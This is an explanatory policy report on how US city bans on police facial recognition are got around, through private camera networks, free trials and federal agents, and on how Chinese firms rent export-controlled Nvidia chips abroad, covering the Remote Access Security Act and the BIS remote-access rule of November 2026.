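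That law, Act 399, makes it a felony for local officials to ignore or refuse formal requests for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. The draft ordinance would have forbidden immigration uses of the face data, but the state could have prosecuted an officer who obeyed it. When French wrote, a federal court order known as a consent decree still kept New Orleans police out of most immigration work and overrode state law. The decree ended in November 2025. The Office of the Independent Police Monitor's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the council copied many of the decree's chapters into city law, but a city ordinance does not override a state statute.

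By December 2025 the council had not authorised the alerts or banned the tips. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the plan for a city-run system had stalled because people feared that state or federal agencies would take it over. "I think we've defaulted to a private model", she told WWNO. In August 2026 the council required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Project NOLA was still offering cameras that month, for fees starting at $20 a month, according to Alex Skopic's *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* in Current Affairs.

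### May a camera owner share what it sees?

Jason Williams, the city's district attorney, defended Project NOLA by comparing Lagarde to a neighbour. Williams said that if Lagarde calls an officer to report a crime on a certain block, that is no different from "Miss Johnson" seeing it from her window. The law supports much of his argument. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, and since *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to use evidence that private people find without official involvement. People in a public street also expect others to see them.

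Lagarde adds that his network is accountable to the people who host its cameras, because any of them can unplug one. Tim Blake, whose French Quarter bar has a camera above the door, says he and his staff feel safer.

But Miss Johnson does not check every passer-by against a list of 250 faces, and the police do not supply her with names. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told WWNO that the arrangement looks like a "shell game" that could get around the limits on police tracking. Courts treat a private search as a government search if the searcher acts as an agent of the police. Lagarde chooses his targets independently, which is evidence that he is not a police agent, but he also accepts requests from police, and the app sent alerts to officers' phones.

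In Baltimore, a private company's aircraft photographed most of the city by day under a contract with the police. A federal appeals court held in 2021, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, that using the images to track people's movements probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The Constitution may still not stop the tips in New Orleans, because Project NOLA has no contract with the city, its cameras cover less ground, and the Baltimore ruling does not bind courts in Louisiana.

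Hosts can unplug their cameras, but that does little for the people being filmed. Most of them are not hosts, and on Bourbon Street they often don't know about the software. A visitor from Houston pointed out to WWNO that voters choose a city government but not a non-profit.

The neighbour argument also doesn't prove what its supporters need it to. Even if Lagarde has every right to telephone the police, the police have no matching right to act on the call. If a city can forbid its officers to run a face search, it can also forbid them to use the results of a search that someone else ran.

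### Free trials and traded data

Face recognition companies can reach police without installing cameras. Clearview AI, which has faced action from privacy regulators in several countries over its image collection, gave free trial accounts to individual officers. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that employees of 1,803 public bodies had used Clearview by February 2020, often without their superiors' knowledge. Los Angeles police ran about 475 searches before their department banned outside face recognition systems in November 2020.

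A city council would normally notice a new technology in the budget, but a free trial doesn't appear there. An officer can sign up with only an email address, leaving the department with no contract or invoice. In a city with a ban, the officer is still breaking the rule, so this is evasion rather than arbitrage, but they are unlikely to be caught.

In 2025, Milwaukee's police considered giving the company Biometrica about 2.5 million booking photographs and jail records in return for two free licences for face recognition software. The city had no ban at the time, but most of its council members wrote to the police chief to oppose the technology. The department has since banned its own use of face recognition.

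The trade would have cost the police almost no money, but the people in the photographs would have lost privacy. A company that obtains such records can also use them to serve customers elsewhere. If Milwaukee had later banned face recognition, the company would still have had the photographs.

### Why local bans do not bind federal agents

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and the Supreme Court has long held that states may not regulate the federal government's operations without Congress's consent. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it overturned the conviction of a postal driver who had no state driving licence. Justice Holmes reasoned that a state could not make federal employees stop work until they satisfied state officials. A city has no more power than its state, so it cannot require an immigration agent to get permission to use a face recognition app. Federal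 statutes and the Fourth Amendment still limit what the agent can do.

Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), the federal government may not order local police to carry out a federal programme, so a city can decline to run face searches for immigration officers. The rule does not protect a city from its own state, as Act 399 shows. A city that holds data may also have to obey a federal warrant, as Chad Marlow of the ACLU told StateScoop about New Orleans. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who has written books on policing and data, told French that it is very hard to keep data from lawful government use once someone has collected it.

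### Immigration agents in cities with bans

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has its own face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, which 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including those taken at border crossings. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said the app had been used for more than 100,000 scans nationwide.

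Minneapolis is the clearest case of federal use in a city with a ban. In January 2026, the *New York Times* reported, citing current and former officials, that agents had used both Mobile Fortify and Clearview during that winter's large immigration operation there. They used such tools to identify protesters as well as immigrants. The city's ordinance forbids its own police to use facial recognition this way, but it could not prevent federal agents from doing so.

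There is less evidence from New Orleans. Edith Romero, who organises for the campaign group Eye on Surveillance, says in Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance* that agents used face recognition apps in the operation that began there in December 2025, but she describes no particular scan. Lagarde says he does not work with ICE. The US Marshals, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the state police unit that patrols New Orleans kept their access to his automatic alerts after the city's police lost theirs. The ACLU of Louisiana doubts he could keep refusing to work with ICE if he were subpoenaed.

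None of these accounts describes federal agents giving a face match to local police in a city with a ban. Customs and Border Protection did open a channel for sharing elsewhere in November 2025, when it released a second app, Mobile Identify, for local officers whom the federal government had authorised to do immigration work. The app left Google's app store about a month later. Cities that ban facial recognition also tend to keep their police out of immigration enforcement, so their officers were unlikely to use it. The documented harm to these bans is therefore limited to residents facing scans the city meant to spare them.

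### Portland's ban on private use

Portland, Oregon, went further than other cities with a second ordinance covering private businesses. Since January 2021, it has barred private entities from using face recognition in "places of public accommodation", which include shops, hotels and bars. People may still unlock their own phones with their faces, and businesses may use the technology where another law requires it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per day of the violation, whichever is greater.

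In New Orleans, such a rule would probably have stopped most of Project NOLA's live alerts to all recipients, including federal agencies that the city cannot command, since many of the cameras hang on bars and hotels. But the rule doesn't cover private homes, and Lagarde could argue that nobody uses face recognition "in" a bar when the camera on its outer wall films the street and the software runs in an office on a university campus. To close these gaps, a council would have to explicitly include cameras that film public streets.

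Portland's ban on private use would not have covered Clearview's trial accounts, the Milwaukee trade or the scans in Minneapolis. It also has a drawback that a ban on police use does not, because it stops a shop from using the technology even to recognise a thief who has threatened its staff.

### Conditions on contracts and data

A council can instead regulate the deals its police make. If Milwaukee had barred departments from trading personal data for services without a public vote, its council could have blocked the exchange with Biometrica. Such a rule covers trial accounts only if it counts free software as an acquisition. San Francisco's 2019 surveillance ordinance did so, although Proposition E has since loosened the ordinance.

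Contract conditions would not have affected Project NOLA, which had no contract. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, tries to address this. It would allow outside access only to entities with a written agreement and make officers log every request for or use of the technology, "including through" any outside entity. Under those terms the app alerts could not have continued informally. An officer who received a telephone tip might still argue that he had gone to an address without requesting or using facial recognition.

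### Bans on receiving results

A ban on receiving results closes that gap. Minneapolis requires officers to delete and stop using any match they receive by accident. That rule would have covered both the app alerts and the later phone calls in New Orleans, and it would have barred Austin's detectives from using any match they got through the Leander emails. A federal agent in Minneapolis could still scan people with Mobile Fortify, but a city officer could not use a name the agent offered.

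Officers may not know that a tip came from a face search, because Lagarde can tell them a wanted man is on Bienville Street without mentioning a camera. A department that deals with him regularly could require him to say whether software made the identification, and refuse tips that leave this out.

Tips about dangerous people are a harder problem, because few police chiefs would tell their officers to ignore them. A council could allow officers to act on an unrequested match when someone's life is in immediate danger, provided they log it and disclose it to the defence. This exception would cover some of Project NOLA's most valuable tips, but not routine calls about people selling drugs.

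## Renting export-controlled chips in another country

The US government can regulate an American chip wherever it goes. But until November 2026, its rules mostly governed who bought a chip and where it went, and put few limits on who used it over a network. So a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best AI chips could lawfully rent them in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan.

### How export controls follow a chip

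The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US president control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of physical goods, software and technology (technical information such as designs). An export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within the same foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through detailed regulations, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains.

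US export controls still apply to an item after its first sale. They cover American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign-made goods that contain enough US content or are made using certain US technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Nvidia's chips are therefore subject to the controls even though factories in Taiwan make them.

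A Malaysian company that buys Nvidia servers and ships them to Shenzhen is re-exporting them, and doing so without a licence is evasion. If the company keeps the servers in Malaysia and gives a Shenzhen company remote access, there is no re-export because the servers haven't moved.

### Why BIS treated rental as a service

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the export regulations applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, which was a service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. If the customer sent its results abroad, the provider was not the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit. The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

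BIS extended this reasoning in two later opinions. In 2011 it decided that cloud providers did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that a foreigner who uses software on a US server without downloading it has not received an export of that software.

Under the 2009 opinion, a provider still needed a licence if it knew its service would directly help with missile work in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. At the time, exporters could ship some computers without a licence as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. BIS held that this condition still applied when the owner used the machine to sell an unregulated service, except in clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody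 could tell which one a user had reached.

Renting out a chip was not an export, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still limit the chip's use abroad by putting a condition on its export licence. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS had this power over foreign data centres with US chips but historically did not use it. Data centres inside the United States were harder to control, because a sale from one US company to another is not an export and so involves no licence to attach a condition to.

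### A rental, step by step

Suppose a Beijing company wants to train a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow it to buy.

1. A US supplier sells Blackwell servers to a data-centre owner in Malaysia. This is an export, but before November 2026 it needed no licence if the owner was not Chinese.
2. The owner installs the servers and leases them to the Beijing company. Customers in South-East Asia often reserve capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan.
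3. The company's engineers log in from Beijing and upload their training data. They can also bring it in person. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, as Fortune (2025) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.
4. The chips train the model, and the engineers copy the finished file back to China. The engineers who flew to Malaysia planned to do the same.
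5. The company runs the model for its users on chips in China.

The last step works because answering users' questions generally takes less powerful hardware than training does. People in the industry told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train abroad and run their models at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*).

Renting chips abroad becomes evasion if the renter hides behind a shell company and gives the provider false papers, or if someone ships the chips on to China. Caijing also counts it as evasion when a company on a US blacklist rents without a licence. That is clearest for companies under Treasury sanctions, which can forbid services as well as goods. It is less clear for companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of items. The speech-recognition company iFlytek went on that list in 2019. According to ForkLog's *Media*,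 its employees later told the *Financial Times* that it rented Nvidia A100 chips it could not buy.

### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, including the A100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These chips calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them under the limits until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Companies in China could also rent the unmodified chips. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

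From 17 November 2023, a supplier needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A Chinese company could therefore no longer have its Singapore subsidiary buy these chips for a data centre in Malaysia unless the supplier had a licence.

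The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, requiring a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and capping imports by a middle tier of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. The cap used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Each country's limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The cap would have limited how many chips were available to rent in those countries, although approved US cloud companies could have built data centres there outside it.

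In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement into a new section of the regulations, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

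By then the government had also begun to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, an older and weaker chip than Blackwell. Licences reportedly capped each Chinese customer at 75,000 H200s, but the same customer could rent any number of Blackwells (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

The rules before November 2026 treated similar arrangements very differently:

| Arrangement | Licence needed? |
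|---|---|
| A supplier ships Blackwell servers to a Beijing company in China | Yes |
| A supplier ships them to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, from November 2023 |
| A supplier ships them to a Malaysian-owned data centre, which rents them to the Beijing company | No |
| A US data centre in Virginia rents them to the Beijing company | No |
| The Beijing company's US subsidiary buys them for use in Virginia | No |

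In the third row, the licence requirement depended on who owned the chips, and the owner was Malaysian. The Beijing company wanted the chips but received only a service.

This depended on the data centre being the real buyer. The 2026 guidance requires a licence when chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a data centre owner orders servers that a single Chinese tenant has already agreed to rent for years, a prosecutor could argue that the servers are for the tenant.

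### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, shows how hard it can be to tell lawful rental from smuggling. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, its Malaysian subsidiary then bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly through the US branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. The data centres that received the chips appeared to serve customers in China. The *Times* noted that this is not necessarily illegal, but can be if done on behalf of a Chinese company.

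Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, although Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, according to Crypto News Navigator. The rest could have been in storage, at sites the staff did not visit, or in China.

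Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips, and Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's main customers, and renting chips in this way was lawful, as Thairath Online explains. Megaspeed still lost business because of the suspicion. In April 2026, Bridge Data Centres, owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, replaced Megaspeed with another cloud provider at a site in Malaysia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

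### Other leases and the August 2026 review

Several other Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad, with no allegation of smuggling.

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Tan cites.
- Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.
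- Tencent is also to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company with about $3 billion of leases to Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*.
- Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres on Nvidia's H20, a chip the United States stopped exporting to China in April 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

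The US government paid closer attention after July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training it on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US export controls.

A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began to review how Chinese companies reach Nvidia chips abroad. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they drew up two lists, one of countries with black markets that send chips into China and one of countries hosting chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The second list was unusual because enforcement staff were tracking an activity that was generally legal. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved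 a draft rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

By November, Chinese companies expected to lose the option of renting chips overseas. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to secure Nvidia capacity abroad, and other companies contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Traders in China also began stockpiling smuggled chips.

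### How much computing power does China rent?

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows what share of their computing Chinese companies use. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, asked the four largest US providers for this figure, none would give it. Researchers have to work from press reports, tender documents and sales figures. They usually measure computing in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's top speed on 8-bit operations with that of an Nvidia H100.

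ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's rented overseas compute at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The article lists the known overseas clusters and gives each a range of possible sizes, narrow where the press had reported a number of chips, as for INF Tech, and wide elsewhere. It also applies a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges many times and adds them up. The largest uncertainty is the size of one Oracle and ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

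King instead estimated upper and lower limits on how much computing Chinese companies rented. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing, which left about 16 million, and then what the leading US AI labs use, which left about 11 million. Adjusting for Nvidia's smaller customers brought the figure to 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could in principle have rented. Her lower limit of 670,000 is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

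Under either estimate, rented chips would provide a little over a third of the AI computing available to China. The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on many of the same press reports. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates a lower share of 23 percent for 2026, rising to as much as 32 percent in 2027 (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

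For comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The ranges for smuggling and rental overlap, so either could be the larger source, but rental is clearly a major one.

Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented in other countries for large-scale training, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train models there. ChinaTalk doubts that large-scale training would work, because of delays in sending data over long distances, but during training most data passes between chips in the same data centre.

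Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. These figures cover all data centres, not only those with AI chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to give BIS clear power over rentals. The House of Representatives passed a first bill that September, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

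The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) adds "remote access" to the acts that BIS can control, alongside export, re-export and in-country transfer. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary must also find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill covers negligent access but does not lower the standard for criminal guilt. It does not itself ban any rentals, and BIS would still have to write rules on which chips, customers and uses need a licence.

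The definition might not cover an engineer who flies to Malaysia and works inside the data centre, because that engineer, unlike a colleague who logs in from a hotel, is arguably in the same place as the chips.

Michael Baumgartner, a supporter of the House bill, told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text applies to any "foreign person", which could include a British or Japanese customer. His description fits the Senate version, which Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in December 2025. The Senate bill applies to people and entities from those four countries, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive goods. It covers access through "cloud infrastructure services, such as servers, processors and storage", according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces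 Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, considers the Senate bill's coverage of cloud services too narrow because it includes only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines and installs its own software. The IAPS paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* distinguishes this from platform as a service, in which the provider also manages the tools for building and training a model, and software as a service, in which the customer uses a finished program. A Chinese company could avoid the bill's restrictions by moving its training to a managed platform that uses the same chips.

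IAPS recommends adding platforms to the Senate bill. It is more cautious about adding finished software, which the House text appears to cover, because doing so would also give BIS power over foreigners' use of American AI models such as chatbots. If Congress grants that power, IAPS wants it to set clear limits.

The Senate had not acted on the bill by mid-November 2026, though Freshfields suggested in July that it could pass as part of the annual defence act. The Cloud Security Act, a separate proposal from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). BIS put its own rule on remote computing into effect on 19 November without waiting for Congress.

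### Should the United States allow rental?

The case against rental is that a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, which undermines controls meant to keep China from using powerful chips for military and surveillance AI. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site, but Tan considers rented ones more than sufficient for training leading models and analysing intelligence. Rental also weakens the United States in negotiations, because an export licence is worth less to a company that can get the same computing power without one.

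Defenders of rental answer that it leaves the United States in control, because a tenant can lose access in a day, whereas a company that has bought a chip keeps it if relations worsen. Tan notes that Washington can use the threat of cutting off access only once, and that using it early would give China more reason to make its own chips. Ending a lease also stops only future work, so a tenant that has already trained a model and copied it home keeps the model.

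Nvidia argues that access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, and software written for Nvidia's chips does take work to move to others. But China already presses its companies to use domestic chips, and Garcia Herrero reports that two leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100. Chinese companies may therefore be renting Nvidia chips because they lack a good substitute, in which case they could switch once one appears. Critics add that cheap access to computing power helps Chinese companies catch up with American AI companies in the meantime.

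Rental could also help US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, but they have the technical means to, and US surveillance law lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is stronger for rental in the United States than in Malaysia, where a local company may own the data centre. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries for that reason. A ban that covered only foreign data centres might push them towards American ones, where the government could watch them more easily.

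Restrictions have drawbacks for other countries too. Data-centre owners in South-East Asia would have to check their customers and could lose many of them. Some owners might buy Chinese chips instead, although China currently has few to export. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in weapons and many other products. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year.

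Tan suggests a narrower rule that would start with customers on the Entity List and require audits only above a certain amount of computing power. BIS would review licences only for clusters large enough to train a leading model. That would spare companies that rent servers to stream films or store files. But it would also give a determined customer a reason to spread its training over several data centres, each below the limit.

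## The US rule of November 2026 on remote computing

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts chip sales to five countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

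### How the rule reaches rentals

BIS has treated renting out computing power as a service since 2009, and the new rule does not directly change that. Companies still need licences only for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of the chips themselves, but whether they need one now depends on who will use the chips over a network. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that BIS has narrowed its position but not entirely abandoned it.

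Lawyers call this an end-use control because it depends on what someone will do with the item. US export law has long contained such controls for weapons programmes. A supplier might sell a pump to a foreign brewery without a licence, yet need one to sell the same pump to a plant that enriches uranium for bombs. BIS has now added another sensitive use, renting computing power to Chinese companies.

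The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a company in Osaka buys 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to serve Japanese hospitals. The supplier needs no licence. A year later the hospitals leave, and the company leases 500 of the chips to a firm in Beijing. The chips stay in the same racks, but their change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the Osaka company needs a licence for the new lease. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

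### The terms of section 744.24

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies when the company that ships or transfers the chips has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them for a covered customer. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who indirectly owns or controls them.

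A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS has applied the same test to chip buyers since 2023. The customer's own location makes no difference, so the Singapore office of a Beijing company is covered, but a Singaporean company that employs Chinese engineers is not. The rule covers computing power that the data centre provides "directly or indirectly", so a licence is still needed if a reseller sits between the data centre and the Beijing company.

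Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, when the memory is sold separately. US export rules usually don't apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that this exception is not available here, so a server builder in Japan cannot avoid the control by installing an American chip in a Japanese machine.

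BIS will review licence applications case by case, so a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster if the data centre obtained a licence for the lease.

### How many chips make up 12 million TPP

A licence is necessary only when a data centre gives covered customers more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough conversion of that threshold into a number of chips. The speeds below are for dense calculations, which BIS uses to measure TPP, rather than the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

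| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 (per Blackwell chip) | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 (per Blackwell chip) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the last two in racks of 72 chips. A GB200 rack has a TPP of 2.88 million, so the limit is a little over four racks. A GB300 rack has a TPP of 4.32 million, so three exceed the limit. The limit is fixed, so it will allow fewer chips with each generation unless BIS raises it.

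The leases that journalists have uncovered far exceed the limit. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia come to nearly eight times the limit if they are GB200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan come to 45 times the limit, and its 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia to 30 times.

A cluster just under the limit is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months. This estimate excludes the experiments and failed runs that precede a final run, and the strongest models of late 2026 need much more computing. The limit would slow a company trying to match those models, but the company could still train smaller models and adapt existing ones.

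### Dividing a lease between data centres

A company could try to stay under the limit by renting 300 B200s at each of ten data centres. The rule addresses the simplest version of this by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with five connected buildings in Johor, for example, can't count each one separately.

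The limit seems to apply to the total a data centre provides to all its covered customers, so a provider could not lease 300 B200s to each of ten Chinese companies at one site. But BIS also describes the control in terms of access for "an entity", which a provider might read as a separate allowance for each customer. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

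The rule is harder to apply to unlinked sites with different owners. If each site stays under 12 million TPP, no single provider seems to need a licence, and the providers may not know about one another. The customer can use ten such small clusters to run separate experiments or answer users' questions. Training one very large model across them is more difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Researchers have developed methods for training across distant clusters with much less communication, but a customer who used them to connect the sites would risk having the sites count as linked data centres. BIS would then have to discover the connection and show that the providers knew of it.

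Splitting leases to stay below the limit could not easily replace all the computing that China rents overseas. ChinaTalk's central estimate of that computing is 1.03 million H100-equivalents. Keeping each lease just below the limit would take about 1,360 unlinked data centres, each with its own contract and customer checks. The allowance is useful to a start-up that needs a few hundred chips, but offers little to a company the size of Alibaba.

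### Recommendation systems and existing leases

Section 744.24 exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could benefit ByteDance and Tencent, which run recommendation systems for huge numbers of users and also develop language models.

A tenant who rents 5,000 chips to recommend videos could switch some of them to training a language model. That change of use would need a licence, but a provider that doesn't monitor its customers' work might never notice it. To police the exemption, BIS would need providers to examine workloads, or at least to get a commitment from the tenant that BIS could act on if it proved false.

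Data centres that were already providing more than the limit to covered customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Continuing an old lease may involve no new export or transfer for BIS to punish, so the rule relies on its power to stop the data centre from buying more chips. This gives an operator that plans to expand a strong reason to comply, but one that has all the chips it wants and a tenant committed for seven years has less to lose, at least until it needs to replace its hardware.

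### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips shipped there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also formally removes the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, with its worldwide licence requirement, and restores the earlier requirements for countries that the United States restricts because of national security, missile technology or arms embargoes.

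Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided that the supplier reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A US cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so the US company would still need a licence to rent those chips to ByteDance for training language models, as any other company would.

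The examples below show how the two requirements work together. "Before" means from November 2023 to 18 November 2026, and the recommender exemption does not apply in any of the examples.

| Arrangement | Before | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese data centre buys B200s and rents 5,000 to a Beijing company | No licence | Licence, because of the customer |
| The same data centre rents 300 to the Beijing company, its only Chinese customer | No licence | No licence |
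| A Malaysian company buys B200s for a data centre that serves only Malaysians | No licence | Licence, because of the destination |
| A US cloud company sends B200s to its own data centre in Malaysia to serve Malaysians | No licence | No licence, but the supplier must report |
| That US company rents 5,000 of them to a Beijing company | No licence | Licence, because of the customer |
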